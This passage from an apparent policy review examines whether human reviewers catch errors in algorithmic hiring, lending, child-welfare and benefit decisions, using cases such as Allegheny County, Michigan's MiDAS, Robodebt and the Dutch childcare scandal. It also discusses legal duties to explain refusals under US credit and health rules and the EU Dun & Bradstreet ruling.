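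Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained a rather different result with professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

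About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference to how often participants followed each system, and they did not follow either very closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the advice. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

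Even so, the advice changed who succeeded. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. A weak influence can have this effect because it pushes every decision in the same direction. If a lender makes 10,000 such choices, raising the probability of one outcome from 50 to 55 percent changes about 500 of them.

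This experiment's evidence on selective adherence is ambiguous. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But they also found that participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much when they had no AI. Someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with software that favours them, without having been persuaded by it.

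*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the best-known test of selective adherence. In two studies, 1,509 participants in the Netherlands made simulated decisions about the employment of school teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In the second study, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

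When the two researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. This is possible, but the study cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. If people defer to human experts as much as to software, an agency would gain little by having a junior official make the recommendation instead of the software.

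These experiments measured how far advice sways people, and the effect ranged from almost total to almost none, so they do not support a single estimate of how often reviewers catch mistakes. In both hiring experiments, however, biased advice produced biased outcomes even though a person made every decision.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The most important evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from a fault in a real system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

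The county later discovered that the software had calculated some scores from wrong data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used these errors to compare the score each worker saw with the score the software should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which the worker had a choice.

Hotline staff relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which cases to investigate. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, but only around 30 percent of the others. When social workers visited families in this range, they opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the rest. The hotline staff had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed score had missed.

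The score also helped them. After it came into use, the share of investigations that led the county to open a new case rose from 18 to 21 percent, while the share of reports investigated stayed about the same.

This is strong evidence that people can correct software in practice, but weaker evidence that they correct wrongful refusals, the mistake that matters most here. A wrongful refusal resembles a score that is too high, since in both cases the software wrongly counts something against a person. Workers clearly corrected overstated scores only in the highest range. They investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label.

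In the terms of the model, the workers rejected 43 percent of the wrong labels, which sounds like a good detection rate. But they also rejected slightly fewer than 34 percent of the correct ones. Much of their apparent success therefore came from overriding the software often, and less from telling good labels from bad. (The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the score covers only part of what they have to consider. They may have had good reasons to close a case with a correct label or to investigate one with a wrong label.)

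The type of fault may explain why workers were better at correcting low scores. The software often recorded a zero where a family had a history with the authorities, and a worker who opened the records could see that history. An alarming phone call is also a good reason to doubt a low score, while an undramatic one does not show that a high score is wrong.

### What the workers had and the participants lacked

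De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not test which conditions helped, but they suggest several. The workers had heard the call, which was not available to the software. They also had access to the original records and time to check them. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

Participants in the experiments had few of these advantages. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their software only the facts about applicants that the professionals could see, so the professionals had no extra information to correct it with. Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute per CV, and the facts in the CVs didn't favour one qualified candidate over another. A bad choice also cost participants in the experiments at most a small sum of money, whereas a hotline worker's mistake may leave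 a child in danger.

This suggests that reviewers most need a source of information that does not depend on the software, such as the payslips that show the loan applicant's parental leave.

A study of court cases fits this explanation. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Before granting one, a court has to check that the claim meets certain requirements, which a person can check against documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who made these checks with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. They were more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements, while people working without it were less accurate than the assistant on all of them.

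Reviewers, like auditors, are therefore likely to be better at catching misapplied rules than bad predictions. Even good reviewers may improve little on a fit score that predicts how well someone will do a job.

The workers' experience may also be hard to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who join after an agency adopts the software will ever learn to decide without it. If they do not, the agency could catch a smaller share of the system's mistakes as experienced staff leave, even if its procedures and staffing levels stay the same.

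### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green's 2022 article is much more pessimistic about human oversight. It begins by surveying 41 laws, proposals and official documents on government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 allow governments to use risky software provided a person oversees it.

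Green then argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and so accept poor recommendations and reject good ones. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also sees a contradiction in the task. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

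If human oversight does not work, policies that require it still make flawed systems acceptable. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of a risk score used in criminal sentencing but allowed judges to use it as long as they exercised discretion. Green replies that the court, which would not trust the score on its own, had little evidence for trusting it when a judge was involved.

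Green argues that human oversight moves the blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the technology companies also blamed the operators. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators made a serious mistake, but they had not decided to buy the system.

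Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision. If the plan relies on staff to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show by experiment that people can do this, testing laypeople first and then the officials who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. Green accepts that software that has proved reliable could decide mostly or entirely alone when the decisions follow clear rules. In Green's view, people should decide without the software if it is not trustworthy and the decisions need a lot of discretion.

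### Where the evidence supports Green and where it does not

People can sometimes oversee algorithms. The Allegheny finding is one example, though Green gives it only half a sentence and sets against it a study in which wrong advice made experts' judgments worse. The default judgment study is another. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked.

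But Green's remedy requires only that oversight works in some places and fails in others, and that an agency cannot tell which to expect without testing. Allegheny County, for example, had reassured the public that its workers used their discretion, and Green cites this as a case of oversight making an algorithm acceptable. The reassurance turned out to be partly justified, but the evidence for it comes from the first 17 months of use and exists only because the software malfunctioned.

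The argument about legitimacy is harder to assess. Green supports it with well-chosen examples but doesn't measure how often governments would have rejected a system if they could not have promised oversight. Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system look more respectable. Evidence about detection rates cannot settle this moral argument. If a benefit rule is itself unfair, for example, a reviewer who applies it correctly will confirm the refusal.

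The experiments that the remedy requires could mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much oversight research consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. If Allegheny had tested laypeople with a score and a short case summary, it might have concluded that people cannot correct the software. The workers succeeded with real calls and records, so a fair test would have needed both. Public approval also suits government agencies better than private employers or insurers, which issue many refusals.

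### Deciding what the reviewer is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain the mixed results in a way that fits Allegheny better. They argue that lawmakers who worry about software's limits tend to add a person and expect the strengths of both. But a person working with software forms a new system with its own weaknesses, which the law rarely takes into account. They recommend that the law regulate the whole system, starting with what the person is there to do.

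A reviewer could have various jobs, such as correcting errors, explaining the decision, treating the applicant with dignity or taking responsibility if something goes wrong, and these require different arrangements. A loan officer who is meant to correct errors needs to see the applicant's payslips and have the power to approve the loan. One who is meant to treat applicants with respect needs to talk to them, and may do that well without ever finding a mistake. If the bank hasn't decided which it wants, it may get an officer who does neither and is there mainly to take the blame.

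Allegheny's workers had a clear role, which was to decide from the call, the records and the score whether to investigate. Their success counts against Green's claim that people cannot oversee software, and it is what one would expect if the design of the role matters. It doesn't prove that design matters, though, because nobody compared the hotline with one where the same workers had a badly designed role.

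A benefit agency could make such a comparison with its own staff. It would take past refusals whose correct outcome it has established and have reviewers decide them again, some with the software's recommendation and some without. To distinguish a detection rate of 30 percent from one of 50 percent, it would need about 93 wrongful refusals in each group by the usual statistical standards, and more if only a few reviewers took part. It would also have to include correct refusals, to measure how many the reviewers reverse by mistake. If reviewers detected more mistakes without the recommendation, the agency could have them reach a provisional decision before seeing it, which Green considers one of the more promising ways to improve oversight.

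## Benefit agencies that removed or weakened human checks

Three government benefit schemes removed or weakened the checks that let staff catch a system's mistakes. Michigan let software issue findings of fraud on its own. Australia's Robodebt scheme stopped collecting payslips and left recipients to disprove a debt that software had calculated. In the Netherlands, officials still reviewed applications for childcare benefit, but they didn't know why the software had selected them. All three schemes also applied bad rules, and all three governments hoped to save or raise money, so the lack of proper review explains only part of the harm.

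### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for its unemployment benefits. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state hoped to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. When the software found signs of a dishonest claim, it could issue a fraud finding and set the penalty. Government Technology reports that the software did this without human backup until 7 August 2015, in cases dating back to 2007.

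*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state then seized people's wages and tax refunds. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a lawsuit alleged the system had sent its questions to the online accounts of people who never saw them and so could not reply. In January 2017 a federal judge stopped the state from collecting these debts unless its staff had reviewed and confirmed each case.

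The error rate usually cited for MiDAS is 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains that this figure came from a check of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The agency upheld the fraud finding in 1,462 of some 22,000 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Its figures are less well known than the earlier ones but more useful, because they separate the cases that software decided alone from those in which a person took part.

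| How the agency made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The agency had to reverse a much smaller share of the investigators' findings, but still nearly half. The investigators may not account for the whole difference between the two groups. Nothing suggests that the agency picked their cases at random, and it may have sent them stronger accusations to begin with.

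On the other hand, the table counts only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out everyone the investigators cleared. Suppose the accusations in both groups were equally unreliable at first, and only 15 in every 100 would have survived the later review. If the investigators confirmed all 15 and 44 percent of their findings were still wrong, they must have issued about 27 findings per 100 accusations, 12 of them wrong. They would then have cleared the other 73 people, who make up 86 percent of the falsely accused. On these assumptions, sending the other 40,195 cases to investigators would have cut the number of wrong findings from about 34,200 to 4,700. The benefit would have been smaller if the investigators started with better cases.

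Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Wage records can show an overpayment, but they provide little evidence of intent, which an agency can usually judge only by hearing the claimant's explanation. More investigators could have prevented these mistakes about intent.

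### Why investigators got it wrong too

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that the cases involving staff had also included contact with the claimant. Many of these decisions were still wrong, mainly because staff were applying a bad rule. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had checked 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

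Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the rest. Averaged over the quarter, the earnings come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who follows this averaging rule will confirm the accusation however long the review takes. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Michigan then reversed these findings unless the employer could supply a weekly breakdown, so a few of the people it cleared may really have been working.

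More staff time could have helped with some of the other mistakes. In 15 percent of the reversals, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. In another 5 percent, it found that there had been no overpayment and therefore no fraud. A further 7.5 percent involved information that arrived after the original decision, so reviewing the case again would have helped more than spending longer on the first review.

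Other causes lay outside the review. Some of the old cases relied on records converted from an earlier computer system, and Ho and colleagues cite warnings in status reports that MiDAS could not read large parts of those records. Michigan had also passed laws restricting eligibility two years before it introduced the system. Bridge Michigan reports that the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40 percent to 27 percent in 2019. Reviewers who applied those laws correctly would have refused many of the same people.

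The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The people who sued waited nearly nine years for a further settlement of $20 million.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia made the same averaging mistake as Michigan, but with a whole year's income. People on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on the amount. The tax office held annual figures. When the two didn't match, benefit officers used to ask the recipient why and, if necessary, get payslips or other records from the employer. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

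The welfare department automated this work in 2016, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes with payslips from more than five years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the software spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

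In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above that. A woman works for 13 fortnights, earning $1,600 in each, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full $500 for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her earnings for the year average $800 a fortnight, so the software treats her as having earned $800 in each fortnight when she had no job. Her benefit on those earnings would have been $150, so she appears to have been overpaid by $350 in each of those 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for $4,550 although she owes nothing.

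An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake immediately, but collecting payslips takes time. At an assumed two hours per case, 20,000 cases a week would require more than 1,300 officers, each spending 30 hours a week on them. The government left that work to recipients, which greatly reduced its own costs and turned the calculated debt into something like a default refusal.

More officers would have helped only if the department had also told them to get the payslips. In the scheme's first stage, in 2015, staff still processed cases by hand, and they too could raise debts from averaged income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this might not be lawful, but the government went ahead with the plan and budgeted for savings of more than a billion Australian dollars.

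In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme's main fault was therefore its unlawful way of calculating debts, which the government could apply to hundreds of thousands of people because human checks were missing.

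### Dutch officials who did not know why

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how review can fail even when a person looks at every selected file. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents later had to prove what they had spent. From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

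The officials therefore did not know the grounds for the software's recommendation, which genuine review requires. They knew that a family was supposed to be risky, but not what to check. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An official who knew that nationality had raised the score could have disregarded it or complained. Without that knowledge, the official was likely to keep looking for something wrong.

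The tax authority could demand repayments that were out of proportion to the problems it found. Suppose a family spends €12,000 on childcare and receives €9,000 in benefit, but cannot prove €500 of the spending. A proportionate correction would be €375. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, the family could have to repay the whole €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019.

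More staff could have made this part of the scandal worse. With more time to read each file, officials would have found more small gaps in the paperwork, and each gap could have cost a family a full year's benefit. To protect parents, officials needed to know why a file had been selected and to have the power to reclaim only the part of the benefit in doubt.

Investigations could also start without the model. The tax authority pursued many parents because it suspected their childminding agency. Amnesty adds that the authority's anti-fraud work had to pay for itself, which gave the authority a reason to reclaim as much as possible. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

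### When only civil servants may decide

Michigan responded to MiDAS by giving all fraud decisions back to trained staff. This protects the accused as long as there are enough staff. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that by December 2022, after a surge of claims and fraud in the pandemic, the state's auditor counted about 800,000 open fraud investigations. In nearly 80 percent of them, the agency had not paid the claims. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but an honest claimant still waiting for a decision is no better off than one who was refused.

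Federal rules push every state towards having people make decisions. Under *merit staffing*, states must give certain jobs to civil servants hired for their ability and protected from political pressure. Congress required this for unemployment insurance in 1939, after complaints that incompetent political appointees were delaying payments. The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs* traces the policy from the Roosevelt administration to Biden's, which restored mandatory merit staffing.

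The current guidance is the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021). As Ho and colleagues explain, only merit staff may analyse facts to determine eligibility, make the decision or advise claimants about their own eligibility. The letter also bans automated findings of overpayment or fraud. The department lists it as active, with no end date. But states that want software to help with claims can find support in the department's 2012 handbook, which accepts that some states decide certain questions automatically, provided that the facts can lead to only one conclusion.

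In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor removed the merit-staff requirement for the Employment Service, effective 19 October. The Employment Service is separate from the unemployment benefits programme, so the rule does not let software decide claims.

Merit staffing becomes a serious constraint when claims rise suddenly. Early in the pandemic, states received 11 to 33 times as many new claims as in the preceding months. Minnesota officials estimated that they needed about 4,000 staff, but they had 1,500. New staff usually train for six to eight weeks, and experienced colleagues have to stop deciding claims to teach them. Nationally, the share of first payments arriving within three weeks fell from about 90 percent to nearly 50 percent.

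Human decisions are not always good either. In 2023, 45 percent of refusals in SNAP, the food aid programme, were improper, up from 34 percent in 2019. The figure includes procedural faults, so some of these households may not have been entitled to food aid. Even so, the rate is too high to be a good standard for software.

Missouri's SNAP agency required applicants to attend an interview but had too few staff to hold the interviews, and then refused people for not having had one. A federal court ordered it to improve and to report its progress. Ho and colleagues point out that Michigan automated recklessly with MiDAS and Missouri barely modernised, yet both ended up in court over arbitrary refusals. The Australian and Dutch schemes also count against relying on merit staffing, because civil servants ran both and each government still applied an unfair rule.

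### What happened when states tried new tools

Ho and colleagues collect several American experiments with software that helps staff decide claims. One was in Wisconsin, which had hired more than 1,300 people and still had 770,000 claims waiting. The state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions to estimate how likely a claim was to deserve approval. The tool cleared the backlog in a month. It could release a claim that was on hold or leave it for a person to decide, and officials stressed that it did not refuse anyone.

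Wisconsin's auditors projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent for the tool, although a state official said it "made no mistakes". They criticised the agency for relying on its initial tests. The agency declined to keep testing, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model. Even so, Wisconsin chose a fairly safe design, because its tool, like Canada's for visitor records, could only approve cases.

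California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's fraud-detection software had flagged. More than half of them, about 600,000, turned out to be legitimate.

Tools can also fail because staff don't trust them. In 2021, Connecticut introduced a program that prepared SNAP renewals for its workers, and the average time to a decision went up. Officials thought poor training had led workers to redo what the program had already done. In one state that used such a program, some workers believed its notes requesting a case review came from a colleague who was shirking.

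Nevada planned a tool that reads the transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting the work from several hours to five minutes. Officials say a person will review every recommendation. But if the five minutes include that review, the person will hardly have time to read a hearing transcript, let alone weigh the evidence.

### Evaluation as due process

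Ho and colleagues conclude from this record that agencies should rely less on a final human signature and more on measuring results. Their legal argument rests on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedures a person is owed before the government takes something away. Courts weigh the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot tell a court how large that risk is. Ho and colleagues derive a duty to evaluate from this, but they admit that no existing law spells it out.

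An agency would first measure how accurate and fast its staff are without the tool. It would then try the tool on a small group of claims, compare the results and keep checking once it is in general use. Low-risk tools, such as software that turns scanned forms into text, would need only simple tests. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recommends that staff regularly check a random sample of the tool's output, which also keeps them in practice.

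Merit staff would spend less time signing off routine cases and more on designing and testing the system, handling difficult claims and hearing appeals. Ho and colleagues argue that final sign-off comes too late to correct a badly designed tool and invites automation bias. In Michigan, investigators confirmed thousands of accusations based on averaged wages, which supports the first point. Testing the averaging rule against a few hundred weekly payslips could have revealed the fault before the agency accused anyone.

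The weakest part of the proposal is its reading of the 2012 handbook. Ho and colleagues suggest that if staff make mistakes in 15 percent of cases with a tool and 25 percent without it, the facts "lead to one conclusion" about which method to use. But the handbook is about the facts of one person's claim, and a better average does not make that claim clear-cut. The average can also hide a change in who is harmed by the mistakes. Out of 1,000 claims, staff without the tool might make 250 mistakes, including 50 wrongful refusals, while staff with it make 150, including 120 wrongful refusals. The total falls by 100, but 70 more people are wrongly refused benefits. An evaluation therefore has to count wrongful refusals separately.

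*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) argues that people should be involved in individual decisions as well as in the design of the system. It agrees with Ho and colleagues that agencies have to monitor whether their methods work, and warns that human oversight needs time, money and training. The disagreement over individual decisions matters most for refusals. Testing can show that a tool makes few mistakes overall, but a claimant with unusual circumstances may still need someone to read the file before payments stop.

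Neither publication identified a benefit agency that had properly tested the alternatives. Ho and colleagues found little independent evaluation of the states' tools, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say existing research does not establish which kinds of oversight work in benefits. Ho and colleagues' best example of sustained testing is the telephone helpline of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS checks a random sample of recorded calls, and in 2023 about nine in ten answers on tax law were correct.

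In 1989 the IRS helpline also tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. Government auditors then found that the IRS had not checked whether staff had used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to fund it further without more testing.

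## What the duty to give reasons changes

Someone who has been refused needs to know what went wrong in their own case, which an agency's overall rate of wrongful refusals doesn't show. American and European laws therefore require organisations to explain some of their refusals. A good explanation can show the applicant what to contest or change, give a reviewer something to check, or give a regulator a record of why the organisation refuses people, but the same explanation rarely does all three.

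### One refused loan, explained in different ways

In the earlier example of the loan applicant on parental leave, the bank's software recorded her leave pay of £1,200 a month as her income and gave her a score of 580, when she needed 620 (all figures are invented). She would have passed with an income of £1,500. Under the bank's own rules, staff should use her normal salary, which is £1,900.

| What the bank writes | Use to the applicant | Use to a reviewer | Use to a regulator |
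|---|---|---|---|
| "Score below threshold" | None | Can confirm that 580 is less than 620 | Can check that everyone faced the same threshold |
| "Income recorded as £1,200; £1,500 required" | Recognises her leave pay and sends her contract | Can compare the figure with her payslips | Little, unless the bank records every refusal this way |
| The full formula and all her data | Probably none | Too long for a ten-minute review | Can run the calculation again |

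Only the second explanation lets her correct the mistake herself. It is less useful to a reviewer than it looks, because the £1,200 matches her recent payslips. An officer who checks only that figure will confirm the refusal, perhaps with more confidence than before.

A regulator learns little from one letter giving a bank's reasons for a refusal. But if the bank stored its reasons in a standard form, the regulator might notice that the bank refused an unusual number of women in their thirties because of their income, and ask how it treats parental leave.

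### What American lenders have to disclose

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender usually has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives specific reasons or explains that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The first explanation in the table would break these rules, which are set out in Regulation B in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

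But they don't require the second. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence", for example, instead of "too short a period of residence". Under that approach, the bank could write only "income". The applicant would know roughly what to check, but she might assume that £1,900 was too low and give up.

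The lender also has some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 10 points for income and 12 for time at her address. If people who only just passed average 25 and 20, income is her weakest factor, 15 points behind. If all applicants average 24 and 27, time at her address is her weakest factor, 15 points behind compared with 14 for income. Both lists of reasons would be accurate, but they would put different reasons first.

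The commentary is stricter and ties the reasons to how the decision was made. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what that employee actually reviewed. An officer who approved the refusal without opening the file would have no reasons of their own to give.

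In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In the second, it told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from its sample form unless they accurately described why the lender had refused. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day and described the step as "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and its commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate.

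Other changes have made the reasons less useful to regulators. A CFPB rule of 1 May 2026, described in *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the reasons for refusals from the data lenders must report on small-business loans. In April the bureau had declared that the act does not cover practices that merely have unequal effects. A regulator who discovered the pattern among women in their thirties would now find it harder to bring a case under that law without evidence of intent.

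According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. If a reporting company supplied such a record and it contributed to a refusal, the lender has to name the company, so the applicant knows where a false record came from. Her rights are different if the lender obtained the record in another way.

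Colorado will soon require something closer to the second explanation. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct it (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). Under that rule, the applicant would see the £1,200. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

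### The €10 phone contract

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The agency supplied nothing further, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had complied.

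CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the judges thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people give their side and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. They are therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and a company is not excused from meeting it because its system is complicated.

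The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the loan applicant, that is the "£1,500 required". This is a good format for contesting a decision, but she might also have passed by borrowing less or staying longer at her address. If the bank had mentioned only those changes, she would not have learned that it had the wrong income.

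Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. The applicant can therefore get a short explanation while an authority examines the full calculation, which is roughly the division in the loan table.

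CK's case also shows that an explanation can be clear and still be wrong. She had reason to doubt hers only because a very good score did not fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a plausible bad score, she could not have told whether the operator had relied on it. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the agency has to explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

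As in the Uber case, this right covers only solely automated decisions, though since SCHUFA these can include a credit score.

### Specific reasons for refusing treatment

Since 1 January 2026, a rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has required many American health insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation. According to HealthPayerIntelligence, the rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid and the related children's programme, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It does not apply to drugs.

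For state-run Medicaid, the eCFR's *Prior authorization requirements* requires the state to send its reason for a refusal to the healthcare provider. This makes sense when a test result is missing, because the doctor can supply it. But a busy practice may not follow up, and this rule does not ensure that the patient sees the reason, though other rules may entitle patients to a notice.

CMS chose not to define "specific reason". *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024), a note by the law firm Manatt, lists some of the agency's examples, such as a reference to the relevant plan provisions or coverage criteria. An insurer might therefore write that a request for a knee operation "does not meet criterion 4". If criterion 4 requires six weeks of physiotherapy and the patient has done eight, the doctor still has to work out that the insurer never received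 the physiotherapist's notes.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that insurers must also publish their refusal rates each year, but not their reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an insurer mostly refuses treatments as unnecessary or mostly rejects incomplete paperwork. For traditional Medicare, CMS is building a record of reasons itself. In July 2026 it issued *Send 'Reason for Denial' Value in Prior Authorization Data* (2026), an instruction to add a reason code to its data on the requests it turns down. Less than three months earlier, the CFPB had removed the equivalent information from its small-business data.

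### Why appeal rates are a poor test of a letter

In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, the CFPB argued that notices help people improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes. This is plausible for a letter that contains the £1,200 figure, but less so for one that contains only the word "income". Either way, the benefit depends on how many people read the letter and act on it.

KFF's figures are for 2025, the last year before the new insurance rule applied. Insurers do not have to publish how many appeals they receive, so the figures for 2026 will not show whether the appeal rate has changed. Most of the insurers also got shorter deadlines for their decisions on the day the rule took effect. A before-and-after comparison should be easier for private Medicare plans, which have reported their numbers of refusals and appeals separately for years.

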